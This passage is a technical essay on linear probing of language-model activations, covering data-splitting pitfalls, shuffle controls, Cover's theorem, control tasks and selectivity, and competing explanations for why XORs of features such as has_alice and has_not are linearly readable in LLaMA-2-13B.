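Other work treats below-chance accuracy as a property of certain datasets. Kowalczyk and Chapelle call this anti-learning in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*. In anti-learning, most algorithms do well on the training set but systematically worse than random on the test set. They distinguish it from overfitting, which alone would lower test accuracy only to chance. Researchers have observed anti-learning with small training samples in high-dimensional spaces. Some versions of XOR data also show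 it, as one would expect from the four statements about Oslo.

### Comparing the remedies

More data was the remedy that Marks chose. It works only if it adds examples to each group that shares a cue. For the majority rule and an exactly balanced group, split 80/20, the expected accuracy is:

| Statements about India | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | 49.2% |

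A dataset with ten times as many countries but still ten statements about each would have the same problem. Similarly, Görgen and colleagues found that adding runs didn't help, but adding many more data points per run did. Marks's larger dataset had only two possible words in each of its last two places, with thousands of texts for each word, so the majority rule would lose only about one percentage point there.

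Splitting by group puts all statements about a city on the same side. The probe then never sees the label of a test statement's negation, and since each city has two true and two false statements, both sides stay exactly balanced. But groups can overlap: "The city of Oslo is in Venezuela" belongs with the statements about Oslo and also with those about Caracas. Keeping every city and every country on one side would mean merging all the linked groups, which could easily put nearly the whole dataset in one group. Splitting by city removes the strongest dependence, and the experimenter can also stratify by country, so that each country has equal numbers of true and false statements on both sides. In the India example, stratifying leaves only the 25 splits with one test statement of each kind, and the accuracy returns to 50%. Exact stratification also worked for Austin and colleagues, whose logistic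 regression returned to an AUROC of 0.50 when they held out one example of each label at a time. Stratification failed when the folds were too small to match the class balance exactly.

The reader in the thread proposed drawing both sets independently, with replacement. The training labels would then carry no information about which statements are in the test set, so the majority rule would score 50%. But some statements would be in both sets. With the reader's suggested 500 training statements from each file of about 1,500, about 28% of the test statements would also be training statements. A probe that had merely memorised its training set would get all of those right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 64%. Removing the duplicates from the test set would bring back the original problem, because the test set would again contain only statements that are not in the training set.

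For a fixed set of facts, such as cities and their countries, splitting by group is the safest choice. When an experimenter can generate as many texts as needed, it's better to generate the training and test sets separately and choose each label by an independent coin flip, so that the label totals aren't forced to balance.

### Random scatter and shuffled labels

These remedies correct the average, but a single result can still be far from it. If a probe guesses on n test examples, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.25/n). This is about 2 percentage points for the roughly 600 test statements about cities and 11 points for a test set of 20. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a simulation by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels.

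Experimenters usually estimate how much scatter to expect by shuffling the labels, training a new probe on the shuffled data, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffled runs do as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. The shuffle has to preserve any structure the experimenter wants to rule out as an explanation. Shuffling labels across the whole city dataset would destroy the exact balance within each country, so the shuffled probes would score about 50%, and a score of 28% on the real labels would look like a discovery. Shuffling only among statements about the same country keeps India's five true and five false labels, and the majority rule scores 28% on the shuffled data too.

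### How many labels a linear probe can fit

Test accuracy needs this much care because training accuracy is useless here. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how useless. Take N training points and label each by a coin flip. Let d be the number of parameters in the probe, including the bias b. If the points are in general position, the probability that some linear probe gets every label right is

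P = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2^(N−1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the probability that N − 1 fair coin flips produce at most d − 1 heads.

The sum above can be proved by adding one point at a time. A plane that labels the existing points also labels the new one, according to which side the new point is on, so every labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some plane that produces it can pass through the new point, because tilting that plane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point uses up one parameter. If S(N, d) is the number of labellings that planes can produce, then S(N, d−1) of them extend in both ways, so S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1), which gives the sum.

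For four points in a plane, d is 3 (two weights and a bias), and the probability of at most two heads in three flips is 7/8. A line can therefore produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

A probe on LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 weights and a bias, so d = 5,121.

- With the 2,400 training statements about cities, 2,399 flips can't give more than 5,120 heads. The probability is exactly 1, and a perfect probe exists for every possible labelling.
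- The larger dataset has 8,000 training texts if Marks split it 80/20 again, which his comment doesn't specify. The expected number of heads is about 4,000, with a standard deviation of 45, so 5,120 is 25 standard deviations above it. The chance that no perfect probe exists is below 1 in 10^136.

The probability falls to one half at N = 2d, or 10,242 training texts, and to less than one in a trillion at 11,000. In both of Marks's datasets, a probe could therefore have reached 100% training accuracy on truth, on likelihood rank or on labels assigned by coin flip.

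General position means that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent, once each has a constant 1 appended for the bias. Activations can violate this condition. Before the first transformer block, all texts that end in "banana" have the same vector at the last position, and no probe can give identical vectors different labels. In later blocks each vector also reflects the preceding text, so identical vectors are unlikely, but the vectors may lie so close to a lower-dimensional subspace that a probe would need very large weights to separate them. Even when the theorem guarantees that a perfect probe exists, training with regularisation or for a limited number of steps may not find it.

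### Control tasks and selectivity

If each example has its own random label, memorising the training set can't help a probe on held-out data. Memorising can help if a word has the same label each time it occurs, because the probe can reuse the labels it has learned. Hewitt and Liang designed their control task to measure this kind of memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they took the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated news text, and drew one at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with probability proportional to the tag's frequency. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, whatever the context, so "run" might always be labelled a preposition. The control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real one. A probe can learn the tags only of words that occur in the training set, which limits the accuracy it can reach on the control task.

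Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the spread of transformers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
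| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe can learn an arbitrary mapping from words to tags almost as well as it can learn parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the arbitrary tags right. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

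Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tags slightly more accurately than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it.

The control task doesn't work for probes of token identity, because the property is itself a function of the word. A random labelling of "banana" and "shed" gives either the original task, the same task with the answers swapped, or one label for both words, so selectivity would be zero or meaningless however well the model encodes the word. The control does make sense for likelihood rank. An experimenter could assign a random label to each distinct token that appears in the ranked place, and test whether a probe at the end of the text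 can learn the labels. If it can, a probe trained on rank might also be using the token's identity. Belinkov points out that the method suits properties of words, and that it's less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang describe their control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether control accuracy is a property of the probe. They ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and also prompting, in which the language model itself outputs the tag after a sequence of trained vectors that serve as an instruction.

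| Probe | Part of speech, GPT-2 | Control task, GPT-2 | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| One or more hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy was lower on the untrained model in every case, and with prompting it fell almost to 6.6%, the accuracy of always giving the most common tag. Control accuracy therefore doesn't depend only on the probe's ability to memorise. To learn a random tag for each word, a probe must tell the words apart, and the trained model evidently makes that easier. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the activations expose word identity very clearly. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activations, but differences between layers or models are hard to interpret.

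Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing is meant to estimate how much information activations R contain about a property T, the best probe is the most accurate one, since any weaker probe underestimates that information. They reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and a probe finding the structure in the representation. They also question penalising memorisation, since knowing a language consists partly of having memorised words.

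They randomise or simplify the activations and keep the real labels. A control function c removes something from each activation vector, and the gain is the information that the removal destroys:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c replaces the vector of a word in context with a fixed vector for that word, so the gain is the information that context adds to word identity. They used multilingual BERT, a transformer, and fixed vectors from fastText, an older method that learns one vector per word. In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduces the uncertainty to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText reduces it to 0.39, so the gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The estimated gain for part of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages and never above 9%. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it was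 positive in all eleven but at most about 12%.

The data processing inequality implies that the true gain can't be negative. Some estimates are negative, such as −4.2% for Turkish, because the probe on BERT's vectors fell further short of the ideal than the probe it was compared with. Pimentel and colleagues accept that real probes differ in how easily they can extract information, and that a theory of this is missing. "Linearly readable" describes this ease of extraction. Their argument shows that selectivity is a poor measure of information, but not that experimenters can ignore the probe's capacity.

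For probes of token identity and rank, a control function is a more useful test than a control task. To find out whether a rank probe uses anything beyond the identity of the ranked token, the experimenter can replace the activations with a fixed vector for that token and measure how much accuracy the probe loses.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two kinds of control are equivalent. They start from the fact that a probe's cross-entropy loss equals

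H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can thus result from informative activations or from a well-fitted probe, which is the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. Subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task gives I(T; R) − I(C; R), where C is the control label, plus a constant and the difference between the two KL terms. If control labels are independent of the activations, I(C; R) is zero, and the result has the same form as the estimate of the gain.

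But Hewitt and Liang's labels aren't independent of the activations, because each label is a function of the word and the activations encode the word. This is why control accuracy changes between GPT-2 and its random copy. The empirical support is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, Zhu and Rudzicz found that selectivity and gain had rank correlations of only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations were similarly low, at 0.06 to 0.18, when they measured the same criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy. Low correlations in both comparisons could just as well mean that all of these rankings are noisy.

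### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Later researchers have adapted the control task to cues other than the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering, on 25 sets of questions. They ran each question again with an instruction to answer immediately, and copied a single activation vector from the written reasoning into this direct run. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Then they trained linear probes to predict the label from the vector alone.

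The vectors from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they split the data by question, and no probe was tested on a chain it had seen in training. That leaves position as an obvious cue. Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe that could tell only how far along the chain a vector came from would beat chance. Two controls address this:

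- The origin control gives each position in the chain one random label, which all vectors at that position share. Only a probe that can read position can learn it. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question or on anything else that distinguishes the vectors there. The best a probe can do is to predict each position's success rate.

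The AUROCs, averaged over the 25 tasks at one layer of each model, were:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

In the origin control, the probes learned arbitrary labels for position with an AUROC of about 0.6, so they can read position to some extent. The real probes do much better, so memorising positions can't account for their scores. The within-position control indicates that the actual relation between position and success contributes very little. This control is more relevant because it preserves the regularity that a real probe could have exploited, whereas the origin control replaces it with an arbitrary one that is harder to learn. Selectivity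 against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, though only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the real probe was close to chance.

Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels separately within each fold, which kept labels from moving between folds. Otherwise, a position with too many recovering vectors in the training folds would have too few in the held-out fold.

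Neither control accounts for token identity. If vectors at numbers or at the word "True" recover the answer more often than vectors at commas, a probe could learn to predict success from the token alone. Shuffling labels within positions would destroy that cue too, so the probe would show high selectivity without detecting anything about whether the model had solved the problem. The same could happen if the probe inferred a question's difficulty from features that easy questions share. Both possibilities would be simple to test by shuffling labels only among vectors at the same token, or only among vectors from the same question.

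## Theory of which token features become linearly readable

Selectivity and clean data splits help show whether a probe's score is genuine, but not why some combinations of features are readable and others aren't. Marks was puzzled that probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read has_alice XOR has_not, a feature with no obvious use. A linear probe can't compute XOR from the two features alone, so the model must have combined them nonlinearly. Simple algebra shows that this takes very little nonlinearity.

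### The interaction term

Let a and b be two features with values 0 and 1, each readable without error. A linear probe can compute "and" with the score a + b − 1.5, which is positive only when both are true, and "or" with a + b − 0.5. It can't compute XOR, because of the inequalities behind the 75% baseline. A more general way to put this uses the interaction term of a function f of the two features:

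Δ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

Every linear score has Δ = 0, whereas an XOR probe needs a negative Δ.

One nonlinear unit removes the obstacle. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and feed-forward layers apply this function or a similar one to each of their units. Take h = ReLU(a + b − 1):

| a | b | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
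| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit computes "and", and the last column is the XOR. A linear probe with access to a, b and h can therefore read the XOR exactly.

Any function f of two binary features a and b equals f(0,0) + αa + βb + Δab for some α, β and Δ. Each of the 5,120 activations in LLaMA-2-13B has this form after averaging over everything else in the text, so the average activation vector is c + au + bv + abΔ, where c, u, v and Δ are now vectors. If Δ points out of the plane that u and v span, the four combinations of a and b form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear probe can separate them in any way. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* made essentially this point, that XOR becomes linearly readable once the model makes any other suitable function of the two features readable. Marks replied that this doesn't resolve the puzzle, because it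 isn't obvious why a model would compute any such function of two arbitrary features.

If Δ lies in the plane, a probe can produce at most 14 of the 16 possible labellings, as in the four-point case of Cover's theorem. XOR can be among the 14. For example, when the point for (1,1) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, a probe can read a, b and their XOR, but not their AND.

All of this assumes that each feature takes two sharp values. A commenter gave a counterexample with thresholds. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let a mean "x₁ is above 0.5" and let b mean "x₂ is above 0.5". A probe can read each feature perfectly, but "a and b" is true in one quarter of the unit square, and no straight line separates exactly that quarter from the rest. The best line gets about 92% of cases right. For XOR the best line gets about 67%, so the usual 75% baseline is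 too high here. Marks accepted the counterexample and proposed ruling out such cases by requiring that the activations for each combination of features cluster around their own mean, with a spread that is small compared with the distances between clusters.

### When random units add up to a signal

A network with random weights also contains nonlinear units, so its activations will usually include some interaction between a and b. Whether a probe can use this interaction depends on how large it is relative to the rest of the activations.

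Suppose a ReLU unit receives x + w_a·a + w_b·b, where x is the contribution from the rest of the text. If x is large enough to keep the unit on for all four combinations of a and b, the unit is linear in a and b. If x keeps the unit off for all four, its output is zero. In both cases it contributes no interaction. Averaged over many texts, the interaction is roughly w_a × w_b × p, where p is the probability density of x near the point where the unit switches on. Halving both weights therefore cuts the interaction to a quarter. This fits the thread's prediction that models will combine very salient features with many others but leave many less salient ones uncombined.

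Small interactions can add up over many units. Suppose each of N units has an interaction of size δ with a random sign, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. A probe that weights every unit by its own interaction has a signal of Nδ² and noise of σδ√N, so its signal-to-noise ratio is √N × δ/σ. If δ is a twentieth of σ, the ratio is 0.5 with 100 units and 3.6 with 5,120.

The noise is not really independent, because the other features interact as well. Each random unit mixes the interactions of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of the m features, so a probe needs roughly as many units as there are pairs to isolate one pair. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a precise version of this for a linear readout from one layer of random units. With m inputs and between m^ℓ and m^(ℓ+1) units, the readout effectively fits a polynomial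 of degree at most ℓ. The XOR of two features has degree 2, so it takes more than about m² units, and a three-way XOR takes more than about m³. With unlimited units, the same thresholds apply to the number of training examples.

With 5,120 units, the thresholds allow about 70 features for two-way XORs and about 17 for three-way XORs. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorems describe the limit of many inputs and a network much simpler than a transformer.

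Fabien Roger, the commenter who distrusted the accuracies far below 50%, built small, randomly initialised networks of ten ReLU layers with skip connections (which add each layer's output to its input, as in the residual stream). Roger gave them inputs made of +1 and −1 entries and probed for XORs of those entries. The XORs were readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each entry was a separate feature.

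The copies increase the number of units per feature without adding information. With twenty features, a probe has 20 numbers from which to separate 190 pairs, or 400 if there are twenty copies of each feature. Roger noted that features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough for this effect.

Sparse features, of which only a few are active at once, need far fewer units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a construction in which each unit checks whether at least two features in a random subset are active. To read "a and b", a probe averages the units whose subsets contain both. Because few features are active, most of those units respond only when a and b are both true, and averaging reduces the effect of the exceptions. For m features, the number of units grows only as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors,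 although the number of pairs grows as m². Any model that computes "and" this way also makes XOR readable, since XOR equals a + b minus twice the "and".

### Rival explanations of readable XORs

The participants in the thread proposed several reasons why LLaMA-2-13B has interactions large enough to read.

**Accidental by-product.** Marks considered two versions of this explanation. The first was that any network of this size would make XORs readable by chance, which he rejected because of the reset network. The second, which he thought most likely, was that XORs become readable by accident because of useful features the model has learned. If a is "first name is Michael" and b is "last name is Jordan", computing "a and b" is useful because it identifies a person. Combining "Alice" and "not" has no comparable use, but many learned features might each correlate slightly with some combination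 of the two, and a probe could add them up. Marks still found this surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise.

A commenter named Hoagy suggested that the XOR of *a* and *b* comes from interference between the two features, not from a separate computation. The model may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both features and the two compete in the softmax.

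Suppose one head gives the name an attention weight of 0.20 in a statement without "not", and "not" takes enough attention to reduce this to 0.167. Let a be 1 for "Alice" and 0 for "Bob", and let b be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. After rescaling, the head writes x₁ = a(1 − b/6). If no other head carries the name, Δ points along the direction for a, and the XOR stays unreadable. If a second head carries the name and "not" doesn't affect it, that head writes x₂ = a along another direction. Then ab = 6(x₂ − x₁), and the XOR equals a + b − 12(x₂ − x₁). The probe succeeds, but it multiplies any noise in x₁ and x₂ by twelve. Hoagy therefore predicted that the activations would lie close to the boundary between the two classes.

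This mechanism might also explain the failure in the reset network. If its heads spread attention almost evenly, adding "not" to a 12-token statement reduces the weight on the name from about 1/12 to about 1/13. Every head's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so attention produces no separate direction for the XOR. The random feed-forward layers could still produce one, but perhaps too weakly for a probe to find.

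**General-purpose computation.** The writer gwern compared early layers to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many complicated functions of its input and only a linear readout is trained. Early in the forward pass, the model has not yet determined which functions the text will require, so it might compute many and discard most of them later. If so, XORs without a clear use should disappear from models with very low loss and from models trained to be sparse, and removing them should make in-context learning worse. Another commenter suggested that training favours representations from which many tasks can be solved with few further nonlinear steps. They considered the reset network a poor test because random weights wouldn't produce such general representations.

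Shah originally suggested **direct usefulness** as the explanation. Later layers can use XORs, so training favors making them readable. Marks argued that usefulness could explain an XOR as pointless as has_true XOR has_banana only if the model had learned to compute XORs in general, and he asked why it would then stop at pairs. Shah expected usefulness to account for some XORs and accident for the rest.

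Their proponents stated only some of the predictions below, and the others follow from the accounts:

| Account | Reset network | Depth | Three-way XORs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of random weights | readable | more readable after more layers | much weaker |
| Accident of learned features | not readable | appear along with the learned features | much weaker |
| Interference | weak or not readable | appear once the features share heads or units | much weaker |
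| General-purpose computation | not readable, if training shapes it | early for gwern, later for the other commenter | no obvious reason to stop at pairs |
| Direct usefulness | not readable | appear before the layers that use them | rare |

The reset network counts against the first account and against a literal reading of the reservoir analogy, because a real reservoir works without training. It doesn't help us choose among the other accounts. It also doesn't entirely rule out random interactions, since training could create the redundancy that Roger's networks needed and random interactions could do the rest.

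Testing probes at different layers could distinguish some of these accounts. The commenter who favoured general representations predicted that XOR probes would do worse before layer 14, whereas under gwern's account they should already do well in early layers. Marks reported results only for layer 14.

Three-way XORs would be an even easier test, since a probe for has_alice XOR has_not XOR label can be trained on the existing activations, but nobody in the thread reported one. The baseline would have to be higher, at 87.5%, because a probe that can read all three features and their pairwise XORs can get seven of the eight combinations right without any three-way interaction.

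The failed attempt with Amazon reviews is weak evidence, but it fits interference and accident somewhat better than the hypothesis that models compute XORs in general. Long, varied reviews add noise, which would obscure a weak interaction but should affect a feature that the model specifically computes less.

### The limit on reading every XOR

The strongest form of the claim, which Marks called "representation of arbitrary XORs", is that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR. Applied repeatedly, this would give three-way XORs, four-way XORs and so on, for a total of roughly 2ⁿ XORs from n features. One commenter asked whether activations with a modest number of dimensions could make all of these readable, and another proved that they can't.

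The proof uses a table with N = 2ⁿ rows and N columns. Each row assigns true or false to each of the n features, and each column is one subset of the features. An entry is −1 if an odd number of the features in the subset are true, and +1 otherwise, so each column is one XOR. If d-dimensional activations make every XOR readable, then each row has an activation vector x_i, each column has a probe y_j, and the sign of the dot product x_i·y_j matches the entry in row i and column j. The dimension d includes one for the probe's bias. The sign-rank of the table is the smallest d for which such vectors exist.

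Jürgen Forster found a way to bound it in 2002. He showed that one can stretch the space and rescale the vectors to length one, without changing any signs, so that the x_i spread evenly in all directions. For each probe, the squares (x_i·y_j)² then add up to N/d. Dot products of unit vectors are at most 1 in absolute value, so each |x_i·y_j| is at least as large as its square. The absolute values therefore add up to at least N/d for each probe, and to at least N²/d over all N probes.

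This total is also the sum of M_ij(x_i·y_j), where M_ij are the entries of the table, because the signs match. Such a sum can't exceed N times the spectral norm of the table, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Any two different XORs agree on exactly half of the combinations, so the columns are orthogonal and the norm is √N. Hence N²/d ≤ N√N, and

d ≥ √N = 2^(n/2)

For 20 features, the bound is 1,024 dimensions, well within the 5,120 of LLaMA-2-13B. For 30 features, it is 32,768, more than six times what the model has. The bound allows at most 24 features in this model, but even 24 might not fit, because the bound gives only the minimum number of dimensions needed.

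Two-way XORs require far fewer dimensions. Giving each of 100 features and each of their 4,950 pairwise XORs its own orthogonal direction takes 5,050 dimensions, which just fits. If three-way XORs also get their own directions, the maximum drops to 31 features.

Models can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions, which researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to make all of them linearly accessible. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the sign-rank bound because XORs are not sparse. Twenty features have about a million XORs, and exactly half of these are true whenever at least one feature is true.

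### Salience and probes that generalise

Marks argues that if XORs are readable, probes should fail on new data, and Shah answers with a point about salience. Both arguments are cases of the same calculation, for a probe trained to read a while b stays fixed.

Let the activations take values ±A along the direction for a and ±X along an orthogonal direction for the XOR. The probe with the widest margin weights the two directions in the ratio A to X, so its scores are ±(A² + X²) in training. When b flips, the contribution of the XOR reverses and the scores become ±(A² − X²). The last two columns below add normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction:

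| A | X | Training score | Score after b flips | Accuracy in training, with noise | Accuracy after flip, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±2 | 0 | 92% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1 | ±2.21 | ±0.21 | 93% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | ±5 | ±3 | 99% | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | ±1 | ±1, reversed | 84% | 16% |

Any advantage for a keeps every case correct when there is no noise, as in Shah's case with A = 2 and X = 1, but with noise the advantage has to be substantial. The last row represents a normalisation that removes the direction for a, as the rescaling in CCS does for the answer word. Shah predicted that a probe trained after such a step would score close to 0% when b flips.

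Marks considers one background feature at a time, but real texts have many, and this changes the result. Suppose 100 background features are constant in training, and a and its XOR with each of them are all equally salient. The probe's training score is then 101 units. If three background features flip, their three XORs reverse, but a and the other 97 XORs still support the correct answer, so the score falls only to 95. The probe fails only when about half of the background features flip at once.

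The collapse to 50% returns if all higher-order XORs are also readable and equally salient. For any background feature that flips, the XORs containing a can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they include that feature. Exactly one XOR in each pair reverses, so half the directions reverse and the score is zero, however many other features stay the same. But the sign-rank bound rules this out for more than 24 features in 5,120 dimensions. Marks's argument is therefore sound against the strongest form of his claim, but much weaker if models make only two-way XORs readable.

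Shah and Marks also disagreed about whether this kind of failure is new. Shah saw it as an ordinary spurious correlation. For example, a game-playing agent trained where monsters are almost always present may keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone. Marks answered that an experimenter can vary shields in the training data, but can't vary every logical combination of every feature. In practice, the problem depends on how salient such combinations are, and both expected the strangest ones to have low salience.

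### Why XOR needs larger readout weights

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found a reason for this difference in a small trained network. The network had 100 yes-or-no inputs, three active at a time, and a layer of 1,000 ReLU units. Newgas trained it to compute the logical AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. There were too few units for each pair to have its own, and the network learned a solution in which every unit contributes to every output.

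Each unit's weights settled close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| v₁ | v₂ | A: 0.1 and 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
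| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear readout can recover any function of v₁ and v₂ from these four numbers:

- v₁ and v₂ = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- v₁ XOR v₂ = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(The paper's formula for v₁ has B1 and B2 the other way round and actually gives v₂, but the weights have the same sizes.)

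This network makes XORs readable as a by-product of computing "and", though it was not trained to compute XORs. The weights for the XOR are about 2.4 times as large as those for v₁, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, so Newgas concludes that they will tend to learn the basic feature rather than the XOR. With a penalty on absolute values instead of squares, this tendency can reverse in some settings.

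We can also calculate from the table what a probe would learn for v₁ if v₂ were always 0 in training. The smallest weights, by sum of squares, that fit the two training rows are 10/3 for A and B1 and −10/3 for B2 and C. With these weights, the probe outputs 0 whenever v₁ is 0. When v₁ is 1, it outputs 1 if v₂ is 0 and 0.83 if v₂ is 1. A cutoff at 0.5 therefore classifies all four cases correctly, even though v₁ and the XOR had the same values in training.

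Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which produced a similar pattern of readout weights. With sparse enough inputs, a layer can therefore make XORs readable without learning anything. With ten or more of the 100 inputs active, training began to produce other solutions, some of which only added the two inputs. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, but has_alice and has_not are each true in half of Marks's statements. In LLaMA-2-13B's training data, the name "Alice" is certainly sparse, but "not" is much less so.

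### XOR from a few probe scores

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) report tests in which linear probes fail on XOR, which could seem to contradict Marks. They study which families of simple probes stay the same under an affine change of the activations' coordinates (a linear map plus a constant shift). They prove that the only such families with finitely many parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and quadratic probes, which can multiply two activations, are degree 2.

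In their synthetic test, a random affine map places two yes-or-no features in 64 dimensions. A linear probe for whether the features are equal (the opposite of XOR) has a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a quadratic probe scores 1.000. An affine map creates no interaction term, so the linear probe would fail with any amount of data.

On balanced XOR data, a logistic regression probe scores 50% rather than 75% because its cross-entropy loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which amounts to guessing. The "or" solution gets 75% of cases right but has a higher loss. The 75% baseline is therefore the highest accuracy a probe can reach without access to an interaction between the features, and a logistic regression may score well below it even when both features are perfectly readable.

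Lee and Kondor then turned to Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. They gave the models texts stating that A, B and C are each true or false, took the activations at the last token, and trained one linear probe for each of the three statements. All three probes were perfect at every layer tested. They then discarded the activations and fitted polynomials to the three probe scores alone, looking for the lowest degree that reached an AUROC of 0.99:

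| Task | Lowest sufficient degree |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A and B and C | 1 |
| at least two of the three | 1 |
| A XOR B | 2 |
| A XOR B XOR C | 3 |

The result was the same at all six layers they tested in each model. For the three-way XOR, degree 1 scored between 0.42 and 0.48, degree 2 at most 0.68, and degree 3 at least 0.999.

The second stage received only three numbers, whereas the full vectors have 768 or 1,024. If Pythia stores A XOR B along a separate direction, the probes for A, B and C aren't trained to detect it, so it is lost before the second stage. Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not the layer, which is right for a few clean scores. But their test can't show whether a linear probe on the full activations would read the XOR, as Marks's probes did on LLaMA-2-13B.

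A second experiment has a similar limitation. A subject and verb agree in number when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on an interaction between the two words. Lee and Kondor applied 30 linear probes to each word and combined the 60 scores. On three Pythia models, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Adding the product of two weighted sums of the scores raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.96.

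Linear and bilinear probes on the full activations of both words scored 20 to 32 points lower than the product of scores. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so that a probe couldn't use the sentence itself as a cue. The model therefore never processed the two words together and couldn't compute an interaction between them. A linear probe on the two joined vectors would have failed to read the interaction even if Pythia computes agreement perfectly within a sentence.

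## Comparisons with reinitialised models

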